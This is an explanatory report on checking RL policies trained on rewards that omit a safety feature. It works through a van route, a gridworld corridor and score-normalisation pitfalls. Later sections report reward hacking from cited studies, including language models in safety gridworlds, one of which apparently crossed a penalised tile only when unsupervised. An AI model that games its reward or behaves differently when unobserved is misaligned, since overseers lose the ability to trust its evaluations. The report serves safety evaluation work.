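# Near-optimal return from an unsafe policy: how to check a policy trained on a reward that leaves something out

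## Rewards, returns and policies: the background

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Engineers use it to train robots, route planners and language models. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. People usually judge a policy by its return, the total reward it is expected to collect. If the reward leaves something out, such as a penalty for entering a dangerous place, a policy trained on it may enter that place on every run and still have a return within a few per cent of the best possible, so an evaluator who looks only at the return will approve it.

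### A drive across town

Suppose a delivery van has to get from its depot to a pharmacy. The standard model for such a task is a Markov decision process. It has states (here, the stretch of road the van is on), actions (the turns available at the end of that stretch) and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after the driver acts. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies this model to a road network of about 200 million states, in which every stretch of road has a zero or negative reward and the destination is a state with zero reward that the trip never leaves.

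The van in this example drives for 5 minutes on the depot road. It can then take the ring road (15 minutes), a short cut past a school gate (14 minutes) or the coast road (55 minutes), so the whole trip takes 20, 19 or 60 minutes. The evaluator does not want vans at the school gate at closing time, so the short cut is a hazard state, meaning one the policy should avoid whether or not a given visit causes harm.

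A policy, written π, assigns to each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. Running it once produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Its return is

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where E stands for the average over runs and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Google Maps model does without discounting (γ = 1), and so does the van example. An optimal policy is one with the highest return, always relative to some particular reward.

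Many reward functions are weighted sums, which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write as

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

Each φ is a reward feature, a measurable property of the state or action, and each w is its weight. For the van, the first feature is minutes of driving, with weight −1. The second equals 1 on the school street and 0 elsewhere, with weight −1.5, so the evaluator would accept up to a minute and a half of delay to keep the van off that street. The full reward includes both features, while the reduced reward, which is used in training, includes only minutes of driving. Nobody has the full reward written down outside test cases.

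Real feature lists have gaps of this kind. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes each road segment by 14 yes-or-no labels for lanes, road type, speed limit and tolls, multiplied by the segment's length. A reward built on these features can penalize a route for using toll roads, but it can't penalize one for passing a school gate, whatever the weights.

### Where rewards come from

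The oldest method is to write the reward by hand. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a freeway, which receives +1 for an action that narrows the speed difference with the nearest traffic and −1 for one that widens it. This reward covers matching speeds but omits keeping a safe distance from the cars ahead and behind, which needs further terms. The usual remedy depends on somebody noticing what is wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes it as a loop in which a designer writes a reward, trains a policy, watches what it does and edits the reward to remove whatever looks wrong.

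Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain demonstrated behaviour, such as the trips drivers really made. On the global road network, the Google Maps study found that a hand-written reward based on travel time reproduced 38.9% of real driving trips exactly. Hand-set penalties raised that to 42.8%, and a reward inferred from past trips raised it to 49.6%. Drivers evidently care about things other than time, and inference recovers some of them. But more than one reward can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes any behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with every demonstration. The algorithm also needs an assumption about how people's preferences determine their actions, for instance that they act optimally apart from random slips. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,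 prove that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor or transition function can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

A third method fits the reward to preferences. People look at two trajectories and pick the better one, and the fitting procedure usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring trajectory τ₁ to τ₂ depends on the difference in their total rewards:

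P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)))

Someone who used the full reward to judge the van's trips in this way would choose the ring road over the short cut about 62 times in 100. If none of the pairs shown includes a trip past the school, the data contain no information about the gate.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from training language models, separates rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer is right, from learned models that approximate a judgment. For tasks without a checkable answer, the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another language model scores one by one. A rubric is a feature list, so it can also leave something out.

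Any method may produce a reduced reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write the true reward as the available reward plus a correction, and observe that correcting only a few transitions may be enough to restore optimal behaviour. For the van, the correction is −1.5 on one street and zero on all the others.

### Occupancy

The occupancy of a policy is how often it visits each state, or takes each action in each state, when it runs. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

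η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

that is, the probability of being in state s and taking action a at step t, discounted and added up over all steps. The expected reward at any one step is the sum, over all pairs of state and action, of the pair's probability times its reward. Discount these sums, add them over the steps and collect the terms that belong to the same pair, and the return becomes

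J(π) = Σ η(s, a) R(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

The short-cut policy visits the depot road once and the school street once, so its return under the full reward is −5 + (−14 − 1.5) = −20.5. A policy that took the short cut on half its trips and the ring road on the rest would have an occupancy of 0.5 on each and a return of −20.25.

Conventions differ a little. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) multiplies the occupancies by (1 − γ), so that they add up to one and form a probability distribution. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) leaves out the discount and sums the visit probabilities. The identity holds under either convention, with the same factor applied to the return.

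Skalse and Abate draw out what makes the identity useful: it splits the calculation of return into two steps, and the first does not involve the reward. An evaluator can count a policy's visits to the school street without having settled what a visit should cost. The second step compresses the whole table of visits into one number, and very different tables can give nearly the same number. When the reduced reward lacks exactly one feature, the hazard, the two returns differ by a single term:

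J_full(π) = J_reduced(π) + w_hazard × (expected visits to the hazard)

with the visits discounted if γ is below 1. For the short cut this is −19 − 1.5 × 1.

### Value scores

Arora and Doshi recommend testing a learned policy by comparing its value with that of a reference policy, and much of the field does so. They advise against relying on the obvious test, a state-by-state comparison of the two policies, because a difference in just one state can make the learned policy fail at the task yet show up as only a small discrepancy. In this report, a value score is any measure based on return.

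Expected value difference, which *Stochastic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits to a 2011 paper by Levine and colleagues, is the gap between two returns:

EVD = J_full(π*) − J_full(π̂)

Here π* is the optimal policy under the full reward, π̂ is the policy derived from the learned or reduced reward, and both are scored with the full reward. Sanghvi and colleagues distinguish two versions of EVD. The plain version tests the learned reward by taking π̂ to be the optimal policy for it. "Stochastic EVD" tests the policy the algorithm actually produced, including any randomness, by using that policy as π̂.

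Inverse learning error makes the comparison separately for every starting state:

ILE = ‖V^π* − V^π̂‖ₚ

V^π lists the return of π from each state, and the norm turns the list of differences into one number (for p = 1 their sum, for p = ∞ the largest). Again, both policies run in the same environment and are scored with the full reward, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017) states. Two different policies can both be optimal, so the error can be zero even when the policies differ.

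Normalised return puts the score on a fixed scale. Karwowski and colleagues set the worst policy at 0 and the best at 1:

normalised return = (J(π) − J_worst) / (J_best − J_worst)

The formula works for any reward, so a report of "98% of optimal" is incomplete unless it specifies the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues instead use "normalized return" to mean the return multiplied by (1 − γ), which has no fixed best or worst value.

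| Score | Policies run | Reward that scores them | The short-cut van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value difference | Optimum for the full reward; optimum for the reduced reward | Full | 0.5 |
| Stochastic EVD | Optimum for the full reward; the trained policy itself | Full | 0.5 |
| Inverse learning error (p = ∞) | As for expected value difference, from every state | Full | 0.5 |
| Normalised return, full | The trained policy, placed between worst and best | Full | 98.75% |
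| Normalised return, reduced | The trained policy, placed between worst and best | Reduced | 100% |

The percentage depends heavily on how bad the worst policy is. Adding a 200-minute detour to the map raises the short cut's percentage from 98.75% to 99.7%, though the van drives the same route as before.

The scores that use the full reward can be computed only when someone knows that reward. Nobody knows it for real road data, so *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead uses the share of the predicted route that matches the driver's and the distance between the two routes' feature totals.

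### Three situations that look alike

A high return from a policy with a fault can arise in three ways, and the remedies differ.

In the first, the score uses the reduced reward. The van's developer trains on minutes, reports minutes and finds that the short cut is the best route. More testing with that reward cannot reveal the school gate. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) formalises this set-up with a visible reward, which the agent observes, and a hidden performance function, which encodes the designer's true safety objective. The "safety gap" is the difference between the two returns. It is 1.5 for the short cut and zero for the ring road.

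In the second, the score uses the full reward and drops sharply. This is ordinary reward hacking, and Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a traffic simulator. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded average speed. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway ran freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The fault is obvious from the scores under the true reward, which were, in thousands, −57.38 for this policy, −2.28 for a model of ordinary human driving and −0.93 for a policy trained on the true reward.

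Training on a flawed reward does not always make the true return collapse. Karwowski and colleagues ran about 30,000 small experiments with pairs of true and substitute rewards. In 19.3% of them, the true return rose at first, then fell as training optimized the substitute more strongly.

This report is mainly about the third situation, in which the score uses the full reward and barely changes, but the behaviour is qualitatively different. The van goes past the school on every trip and loses half a minute's worth of return. If the weight on the school street were raised from −1.5 to −100, the same policy, with the same occupancy, would be the worst of the three routes, with a normalised return of 0. An evaluator may well also have a rule that vans must stay away from the gate, which a penalty of 1.5 minutes in the reward expresses poorly. The first situation often occurs with the third,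 because a developer who trained on the reduced reward usually has nothing else to score with.

Existing definitions of reward hacking do not identify this case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two rewards as a hackable pair if some policy earns more than another under the first reward and less under the second. The van's two rewards meet this definition, but they would also meet it at a weight of −100, because the definition ignores the size of the loss. Laidlaw and colleagues do set a threshold, and count a case as reward hacking only if the optimised policy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as current human practice. If the firm's drivers now average −22 under the full reward, the short-cut policy does better than they do, so by this definition it is not reward hacking.

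Policies with similar returns can behave differently even when the reward omits no feature, a familiar finding in reinforcement learning. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite several earlier studies in which training runs reached similar returns but produced policies that behaved and failed differently. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, give a clearer example from CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart must keep a pole upright. The reward there fully covers the safety constraint, because the policy earns reward at every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. They checked six policies with near-maximal average return and could prove none of them safe for 200 steps. Such a check can raise false alarms, but for two of the six they found actual runs that failed. One of these two policies failed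 from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting positions, so a test of 1,000 runs would almost certainly miss the fault. Averaging over starting positions hid that fault, whereas the van's fault occurs on every trip and can be found from one recorded route.

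## Build a small test case with a known answer

The fault in the van's route was easy to measure because the example specified a penalty for passing the school gate. Real projects don't have that number, so an evaluator should first try any set of checks on a case small enough to write down the full reward and solve exactly. If a check misses a fault there, it shouldn't be trusted on a system where nobody knows the right answer.

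*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) contains a well-known set of such cases. In each, an agent, the program choosing the moves, goes one cell at a time across a grid of at most ten cells by ten. In several of the grids, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per move, without discounting. Every grid also has a performance function, hidden from the agent, which serves as the full reward. In one grid, a box stands in the agent's way. The agent can push it right, where it can still be moved back, or down, where it can't. The performance function subtracts 5 points for a box stuck against a wall and 10 for one stuck in a corner, while the visible reward doesn't depend on the box. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms on this grid for a million moves each. Both learned to earn a high visible reward and disregarded where the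 box ended up.

Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. Leike and colleagues describe their grids as minimal checks. An algorithm that behaves unsafely on a tiny grid is unlikely to do better in a complicated setting, but good behaviour on the grid doesn't prove that the problem is absent elsewhere.

The optimum needs to be exact and calculated for the rules the test uses. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the 2017 grids into text so that language models could play them. They wanted cases that researchers can reproduce at will, because most recent examples of reward hacking were discovered after the fact, in large commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain. In one grid, a boat race, the agent gains 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 point per move. Çağatan and Zhao give the maximum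 visible score as about 50, an estimate from the 2017 paper, but the 2017 episodes lasted 100 moves and theirs lasted 50. Stepping back and forth onto one arrow tile nets 1 point every two moves, and Leike and colleagues note that proper laps earn the same, so the maximum for 50 moves is about 25. The model Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored 24.07, which is about half the listed maximum but nearly the highest score possible in 50 moves.

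### The corridor

The test case for the rest of this report is a corridor with two rows of nine cells.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row (U) | | | | | | | | | |
| Lower row (L) | start | | | | hazard | hazard | | | goal |

The agent starts at L0 and can move up, down, left or right. It never slips, so every move has the intended effect, except that a move off the board leaves the agent where it is. The run ends at L8. The full reward has three features: reaching the goal pays 100, each move costs 1, and each entry into L4 or L5 costs 2. There is no discounting, so the return of a run that reaches the goal is

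J_full = 100 − (number of moves) − 2 × (number of hazard entries)

The reduced reward leaves out the last term.

### Solving it by value iteration

Let V(s) be the best return the agent can still collect from cell s. A single move yields its own reward plus the value of the cell it leads to, so the best values satisfy

V(s) = maximum over the four moves of [ R(s, a) + V(s′) ]

where s′ is the cell that move a leads to. Value iteration turns this equation into an update rule, as the textbook chapter *Dynamic Programming* explains. Give the goal a value of 0, since nothing more can happen there, and start every other cell at any value, for instance 0. Then recompute all the cells from the previous values, again and again, and stop when the largest change in a sweep over the board is negligible.

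The method needs a complete model of the environment, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which is a good reason to use an invented case. Without discounting, it also needs a guarantee that the values converge. *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration* (2026) gives a standard condition: at least one policy reaches the end, and any policy that doesn't has a return of minus infinity from some state. The corridor meets this condition because a route to the goal exists and an agent that never reaches the goal loses at least 1 point per move.

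In the first sweep, L7 and U8 rise to 99, because a single move from either reaches the goal (100 − 1). Every other cell drops to −1. In the second sweep L6 and U7 become 98, and in the third L5 and U6 become 97. L5 is a hazard, but the hazard penalty applies on entry, so L5 has the same value as a safe cell would. Moving right from L4 subtracts 1 for the move and 2 for entering the hazard, so L4 gets 97 − 3 = 94 in the fourth sweep. L3 then gets 94 − 3 = 91.

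That 91 is too low. After k sweeps, a cell's value is the most the agent can collect from there in k moves, and the detour through the upper row takes two more moves than the direct route. Each of the first four cells therefore holds the direct route's value for two sweeps before the detour's value replaces it.

| Cell | Value when the goal first counts | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| L3 | 91 (sweep 5) | 93 (sweep 7) |
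| L2 | 90 (sweep 6) | 92 (sweep 8) |
| L1 | 89 (sweep 7) | 91 (sweep 9) |
| L0 | 88 (sweep 8) | 90 (sweep 10) |

The value of the starting cell, L0, is 88 after both sweep 8 and sweep 9. Someone who watched only that cell might stop there and record 88 as the best possible return, which would make the route through the hazards appear to lose nothing. The stopping rule avoids this mistake because it covers every cell, and U0 jumps from −8 to 91 between those two sweeps. The calculation ends after sweep 11, which changes no values.

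| Best value from each cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row, either reward | 91 | 92 | 93 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| Lower row, full reward | 90 | 91 | 92 | 93 | 94 | 97 | 98 | 99 | goal |
| Lower row, reduced reward | 92 | 93 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | goal |

In each cell, a best policy takes a move that attains the maximum, and often there are several. At L0, L1 and L2 the agent can go up or right without loss, while at L3 it has to go up. Once past the hazards, it can come back down at column 6, 7 or 8. This gives twelve best routes, all ten moves long. *Dynamic Programming* has a similar case, a gambling problem with a family of optimal policies. An evaluator should record every best move for each cell, because a policy can choose a different best move from the solver's and still be optimal.

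### Deleting the hazard feature

| Route | Moves | Hazard entries | Full return | Reduced return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour through the upper row | 10 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Direct, along the lower row | 8 | 2 | 88 | 92 |
| Into L4, then up and along the upper row | 10 | 1 | 88 | 90 |

The detour scores 2 points more than the direct route under the full reward but 2 points less when the hazard feature is left out, so any training method that works will then produce a policy that takes the direct route. That policy's full return is 88, which is 97.8% of the best possible. Because nothing in the corridor is random, it also makes 2 hazard entries on every run, compared with 0 for the detour.

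The route in the last row also has a full return of 88 but half as many hazard entries. Someone who knows only that a policy scored 88 can't tell which of the two routes it took.

The 97.8% is one return divided by the other. The normalised return from the previous section, which puts the worst policy at 0, doesn't work here because the worst policy never finishes, so its return is minus infinity. A limit of 100 moves, as in the 2017 grids, makes that return finite. The worst policy then walks to the hazards and moves back and forth between them for a return of −294, and on that scale the direct route scores 99.5%. With the same limit, an agent that stands at L0 and pushes against the wall gets −100, even though it never enters a hazard. Leike and colleagues note that under their performance functions, too, an agent that does nothing may score below one that reaches the goal unsafely. The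 full return measures both finishing the task and avoiding hazards, so it can't rank policies by safety alone.

The loss from taking the direct route depends on the penalty. If each hazard entry subtracts c points instead of 2, the direct route's full return is 92 − 2c, and the detour's remains 90. When c is above 1, the detour is better by 2c − 2 points.

| Penalty per entry (c) | Best route under the full reward | Full return of the direct route | Share of the best return |
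|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Direct | 91 | 100% |
| 1.5 | Detour | 89 | 98.9% |
| 2 | Detour | 88 | 97.8% |
| 6 | Detour | 80 | 88.9% |
| 20 | Detour | 52 | 57.8% |

The trained policy is the same in every row because the reduced reward leaves out the penalty c. With a pass mark of 95%, the direct route would pass at any penalty up to 3.25. Below a penalty of 1, even an optimal policy for the full reward goes through the hazards, so a ban on entering them would have to be a separate rule, as at the school gate.

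The code for the corridor is worth testing before anything is trained in it. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommends first running a few hand-written policies, including a random one, one that does nothing, a safe one and a deliberately bad one. If any of them gets an impossible score, the environment is wrong. In the corridor, the direct route must return exactly 88 and 92 under the two rewards, the detour 90 under both, and pushing against the wall −100 under both. Bista also lists mistakes at the end of an episode among the common bugs. If the programmer forgets to end the run at L8, the agent can step off the goal and back on for a net gain of 98 every two moves, and the values grow without limit.

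### Faulty reward or failed training?

A policy may walk through a hazard because the reward is faulty or because training failed to find a good policy for a sound reward. The two problems need different fixes, and the evaluator can't tell them apart from the trajectory alone. The evaluator can tell by using an exact solver to compute the best policy for the training reward and comparing the trained policy with it.

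Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, a paper about a teaching tool, shows how easily people confuse the two. The tool trains an agent by Q-learning, which does not need a model of the environment. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each for the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every move it adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

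Here r is the reward the agent has just received, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′, and α sets the size of the adjustment. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, the estimates in such a table converge to the true best values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. In practice, training stops after a limited number of episodes, and the agent may have tried some actions rarely or never.

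Jueng's board is a 5×5 grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, entering either of two pits ends the episode with a reward of −10, and any other move gives a reward of −0.1. The discount factor is 0.95. The shortest route to the goal takes eight moves and the shortest route to a pit takes four.

Jueng first changed the pit reward from −10 to +5 and trained ten agents with different random seeds, letting them move at random 30% of the time. All ten learned to head for a pit, and every training episode ended in one. It looks like an agent exploiting a badly written reward, and Jueng admits to having read it that way at first. But under the reward as written, the pit is the worse choice:

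Value of the goal from the start: 0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 6.38

Value of a +5 pit from the start: 0.95³ × 5 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 4.00

The best policy still goes to the goal. The agents never learned this because the pits are closer and end the episode, so the goal's higher value had little chance to spread back to the start. Jueng classifies this as an exploration failure.

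With a pit reward of +20, all ten agents again headed for a pit. This time they were right, in the sense that the pit is now worth 16.86 from the start and the best policy goes there too. The fault lies in the reward. Jueng located the boundary between the two cases at a pit reward of 7.774, and the same number comes out of setting the two values above equal:

0.95³ × R_pit − 0.285 = 6.380, so R_pit = 7.774

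The remedy for the +5 agents is to train longer or with more random moves. Jueng did not test this, although with the original rewards, even agents that moved entirely at random during training learned an optimal policy. The same change would only make the +20 agents more reliable at finding the pit, so someone has to correct their reward.

An exact solution is rarely available outside test cases, but Bista suggests three questions that help identify an exploration failure. Does a random policy ever receive a positive reward? Does a scripted expert solve the task? Is the reward beyond the agent's effective horizon, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) moves for a discount factor γ? On Jueng's board the horizon is 20 moves and the goal is 8 moves away, so discounting does not explain a failure to reach it.

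In the corridor, the same comparison gives four cases.

| Reward used in training | Route learned | Return under that reward | Best under that reward | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | Direct | 92 | 92 | The reward omits the hazard |
| Full | Direct | 88 | 90 | Training failed |
| Full | Detour | 90 | 90 | No fault |
| Reduced | Detour | 90 | 92 | Training failed, and the agent avoids the hazards by luck |

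The last case is easy to overlook because the agent behaves exactly as the evaluator wanted. But the reward is still faulty, and further training would move the agent onto the direct route. Çağatan and Zhao found a similar accident in a grid that tests whether an agent accepts being switched off. Of the four models they tested, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the best hidden score, 41.27, against a visible score of −1.64. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch-off tile for an object to collect and walked straight into it.

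The comparison also casts doubt on one of Çağatan and Zhao's diagnoses. In the grid with the absent supervisor, a short route to the goal crosses a tile for which the visible reward deducts 30 points only if a supervisor is present. The hidden score always deducts the 30 points. They trained language models of several sizes on the visible reward, and the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reached about 40 visible and 25 hidden points. They attribute the gap to exploration, saying that the model settles on the short route before it finds the safe one.

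Too little exploration does not seem to explain the largest model's behavior. If the supervisor is absent in half of the episodes, as in the 2017 version, a model that always crossed the tile would lose an average of 15 points to the visible penalty. The goal pays 50, so its visible score could not exceed 35. The largest model scored 40, so it must usually have taken the long route when supervised, which means it had discovered that route. If it crossed the tile only when unsupervised, its hidden score would be 15 points below its visible one, which matches the reported gap. Exploration may well explain the smaller models, some of which had visible scores of about 25 and hidden scores of about 10, as a model that always crossed the tile might. For the largest model, crossing the tile without a supervisor is the best policy under the visible reward, and more exploration would not change that.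 The reward would have to include the penalty in unsupervised episodes too.

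## Work out what a small loss of return does and does not show

The direct route through the corridor earns 97.8% of the best possible return, but it enters a hazard cell twice on every run. The 2 points it loses are a larger penalty minus what it gains by taking fewer moves. An evaluator can't work out either amount from the percentage alone.

### The loss identity

When the reduced reward omits only the hazard penalty, a policy's full return is its reduced return minus c × N(π), where c is the penalty per hazard entry and N(π) is the number of entries on an average run. Write this once for the reference policy π*, the best policy under the full reward, and once for the trained policy π̂. Subtracting one from the other gives

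J_full(π*) − J_full(π̂) = c × [N(π̂) − N(π*)] − [J_reduced(π̂) − J_reduced(π*)]

The left side is the loss in full return, which equals c times the number of extra hazard entries, minus the trained policy's advantage under the reduced reward. In the corridor, the direct route has 2 extra entries at 2 points each and an advantage of 92 − 90 = 2, so the loss is 2 × 2 − 2 = 2. For the van on the school street, the loss is 1.5 × 1 − 1 = 0.5.

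If training has found the best policy for the reduced reward, the advantage can't be negative. The loss can't be negative either, because the reference is the best policy under the full reward. The penalty for the extra entries equals the advantage plus the loss, so leaving a penalty out of the reward never makes a fully trained policy enter the hazard less often. The loss is small whenever the penalty and the advantage are nearly equal. With c at 1.01, the direct route loses 0.02 points, about 0.02% of the best return, and still enters a hazard twice per run.

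Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves a general version of this contrast. If two rewards differ by at most δ for every state and action, the best achievable values differ by at most δ/(1 − γ). The best policy has no such guarantee, because where two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can leave only one of them optimal, and the policy may have to switch. The corridor has such a tie at c = 1. As c rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the best return falls from 90.02 to 90, while the best policy's hazard entries drop from 2 to 0. Xu's bound assumes discounting and can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 2 points could change the values by up to 200 under the bound. The identity gives the exact loss, but only for an omission that the evaluator knows about.

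To find out how much exposure a given loss allows, solve the identity for the extra entries:

extra entries = (loss + advantage) / c

The evaluator can use the training reward to measure the advantage. In the corridor, the advantage is at most 2, because no policy collects more than 92. A pass mark of 95% allows a loss of up to 4.5 points, so a policy that passes makes at most 6.5/c extra entries per run. The last column of this table shows how often an agent could take the direct route instead of the detour and still pass.

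| Penalty per entry (c) | Upper limit on extra entries per run | Share of runs that can take the direct route |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.25 | 100% |
| 6 | 1.08 | 45% |
| 20 | 0.33 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 2.3% |

The same pass mark limits exposure fairly strictly at c = 100 but does not rule out the direct route at c = 2. An evaluator who doesn't know c can't tell which case applies, and the limit disappears as c approaches zero.

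Even then, the evaluator can use the identity by counting the extra hazard entries in recorded runs, computing the advantage from the training reward, and dividing the advantage by the number of extra entries. In the corridor this gives 2/2 = 1, so the direct route is worth taking only if a hazard entry is less bad than one extra move. Most people can judge whether it is without putting a number on c.

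Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, construct the extreme case, in which the reward gives no weight to the behaviour at issue. Each run starts down one of M branches at random, and every step earns a reward of 1 whatever the agent does. Each of M candidate policies takes an unusual action on one branch only. All of them are optimal, so the return can't distinguish them. An auditor who can ask what the policy does in one state at a time needs at least 899 questions to identify one policy among 1,000 with 90% reliability. Shihab and colleagues stress that the difficulty comes from how hard each policy's difference is to find. A large set of near-optimal policies is easy to audit if every answer rules out many of them. The corridor is also easy to audit, because a single recorded run shows the route.

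### How a score hides the change

The 97.8% is one of the lower scores the direct route can receive. The other scores below come from the same two policies.

| Scoring method | Direct route | Detour | Direct as a share of detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full return from L0 | 88 | 90 | 97.8% |
| Return without the hazard penalty | 92 | 90 | 102.2% |
| Full return with a goal worth 1,000 | 988 | 990 | 99.8% |
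| Full return averaged over 17 starting cells | 94.2 | 94.6 | 99.5% |
| Points above a random policy | 168.4 | 170.4 | 98.8% |

If the reward used for scoring also omits the hazard, c is zero, and the identity turns the advantage of 2 into a loss of −2. The resulting score of 102.2% is suspicious because no policy can beat the optimum under the reward that defines it. A score above 100% therefore means that the reference is not optimal for the reward used for scoring. But if the evaluator recomputes the best return with the same reduced reward, the denominator becomes 92 and the score becomes 100%, which gives no sign of a problem.

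Raising the goal from 100 to 1,000 points changes neither route. It adds 900 points to both returns, so the loss of 2 points becomes a smaller share of the total. This can also hide a large penalty. At 20 points per entry, the direct route earned 57.8% of the best return when the goal was worth 100 points. When the goal is worth 1,000, the same route earns 952 out of 990, or 96.2%, which would pass a 95% threshold.

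Averaging over starting positions also makes the loss look smaller. Suppose an evaluator starts one run in each of the corridor's 17 cells other than the goal. From the upper row, both policies can reach the goal without meeting a hazard. From L4 onwards, the agent is already in the hazard or past it, and both policies do the same thing. Only runs from L0 to L3 lose 2 points each, so the average loss over all 17 runs is less than half a point. If every real run begins at L0, the loss is 2 points per run.

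The 99.5% average also depends on how the policy breaks ties. From the upper row, going down before the hazards takes as many moves as going down after them, so both routes are optimal under the reduced reward. If the agent always goes down at once, it walks through one or both hazard cells from six of the upper starts, and the average falls to 98.1%. An evaluator who reports such an average should state the tie-breaking rule.

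Many published scores set a random policy at 0% and the reference at 100%. In the corridor, a random policy that chooses each of the four moves with equal probability takes about 157 moves to reach the goal and enters a hazard about 12 times, for a return of roughly −80. With the detour as the reference, the direct route scores 98.8%. A larger penalty lowers this score only slightly because the random policy incurs it too. At 20 points per entry, the random policy's return drops to about −289, and the direct route still scores 90%.

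Recorded data can provide the baseline instead. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows a standard benchmark protocol that scores the lowest return in the dataset as 0 and the highest as 1. A single recorded episode with a very low return then raises every policy's score, much as the 200-minute detour did for the van. The protocol compensates for this by reporting safety costs separately.

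Reporting the loss in points as well as per cent removes part of the problem, because the loss is 2 points with either goal and either baseline. It still shrinks when averaged over starting cells and changes sign when the scorer omits the hazard, so those two choices need to be stated next to the score.

### Three wrong weights that cost almost nothing

In an experiment in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) show a case where errors in a reward barely change the return. They simulate a building with eight zones. One program, the leader, sets the insulation and airflow, and another, the follower, runs the heating and cooling. The follower's reward subtracts a weighted sum of squared temperature deviations, with one weight per zone, and a small penalty for control. The leader has no access to those weights,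 so it estimates them from the follower's behaviour by inverse reinforcement learning and uses the estimate to predict how the follower will respond to changes in the building.

In one test, Kusaka and colleagues fixed three of the estimated weights at 1, 1 and 1, although the true values were 8, 3 and 8. The leader's return was −129.94, compared with −129.59 when it could estimate all the weights. The difference of 0.35 is well within the variation between training runs.

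They had picked the three features that were least "excited", meaning that the follower's choices made little difference to them. Suppose the matrix Σ records how much the expected feature totals vary and move together across the follower's possible actions. Then any weights w that satisfy

Σ (w − w*) = 0

explain an optimal follower's behaviour exactly as well as the true weights w*. In a direction where the features hardly vary, Σ is close to zero, so even a large error in w almost vanishes from the product. The follower's behaviour contains little information about such weights, and the leader's algorithm deliberately discards these directions when it updates the building.

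In a simple analogue from the corridor, every route to the goal has to reach column 4 for a first time. If a feature records that event and its weight changes from −1 to −8, every route loses another 7 points. The agent's choice among routes stays the same, so no amount of data on its routes could show which weight is right.

A second result from the same building makes the return look even less informative about the weights. Kusaka and colleagues fixed the three largest weights, which make up about 80% of the total, at their true values. The leader's return fell by about 12 points, to −141.43, compared with a third of a point when three weights were wrong. The 12-point drop apparently happened because the algorithm could no longer adjust its estimate in the directions of the fixed weights.

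This is evidence only about the leader's return. The follower kept its true reward throughout, so the wrong weights never controlled the heating. The test can't show how the three zones would fare under a controller trained to treat a weight of 8 as a weight of 1. And a feature that hardly varies in one building may vary a lot in another.

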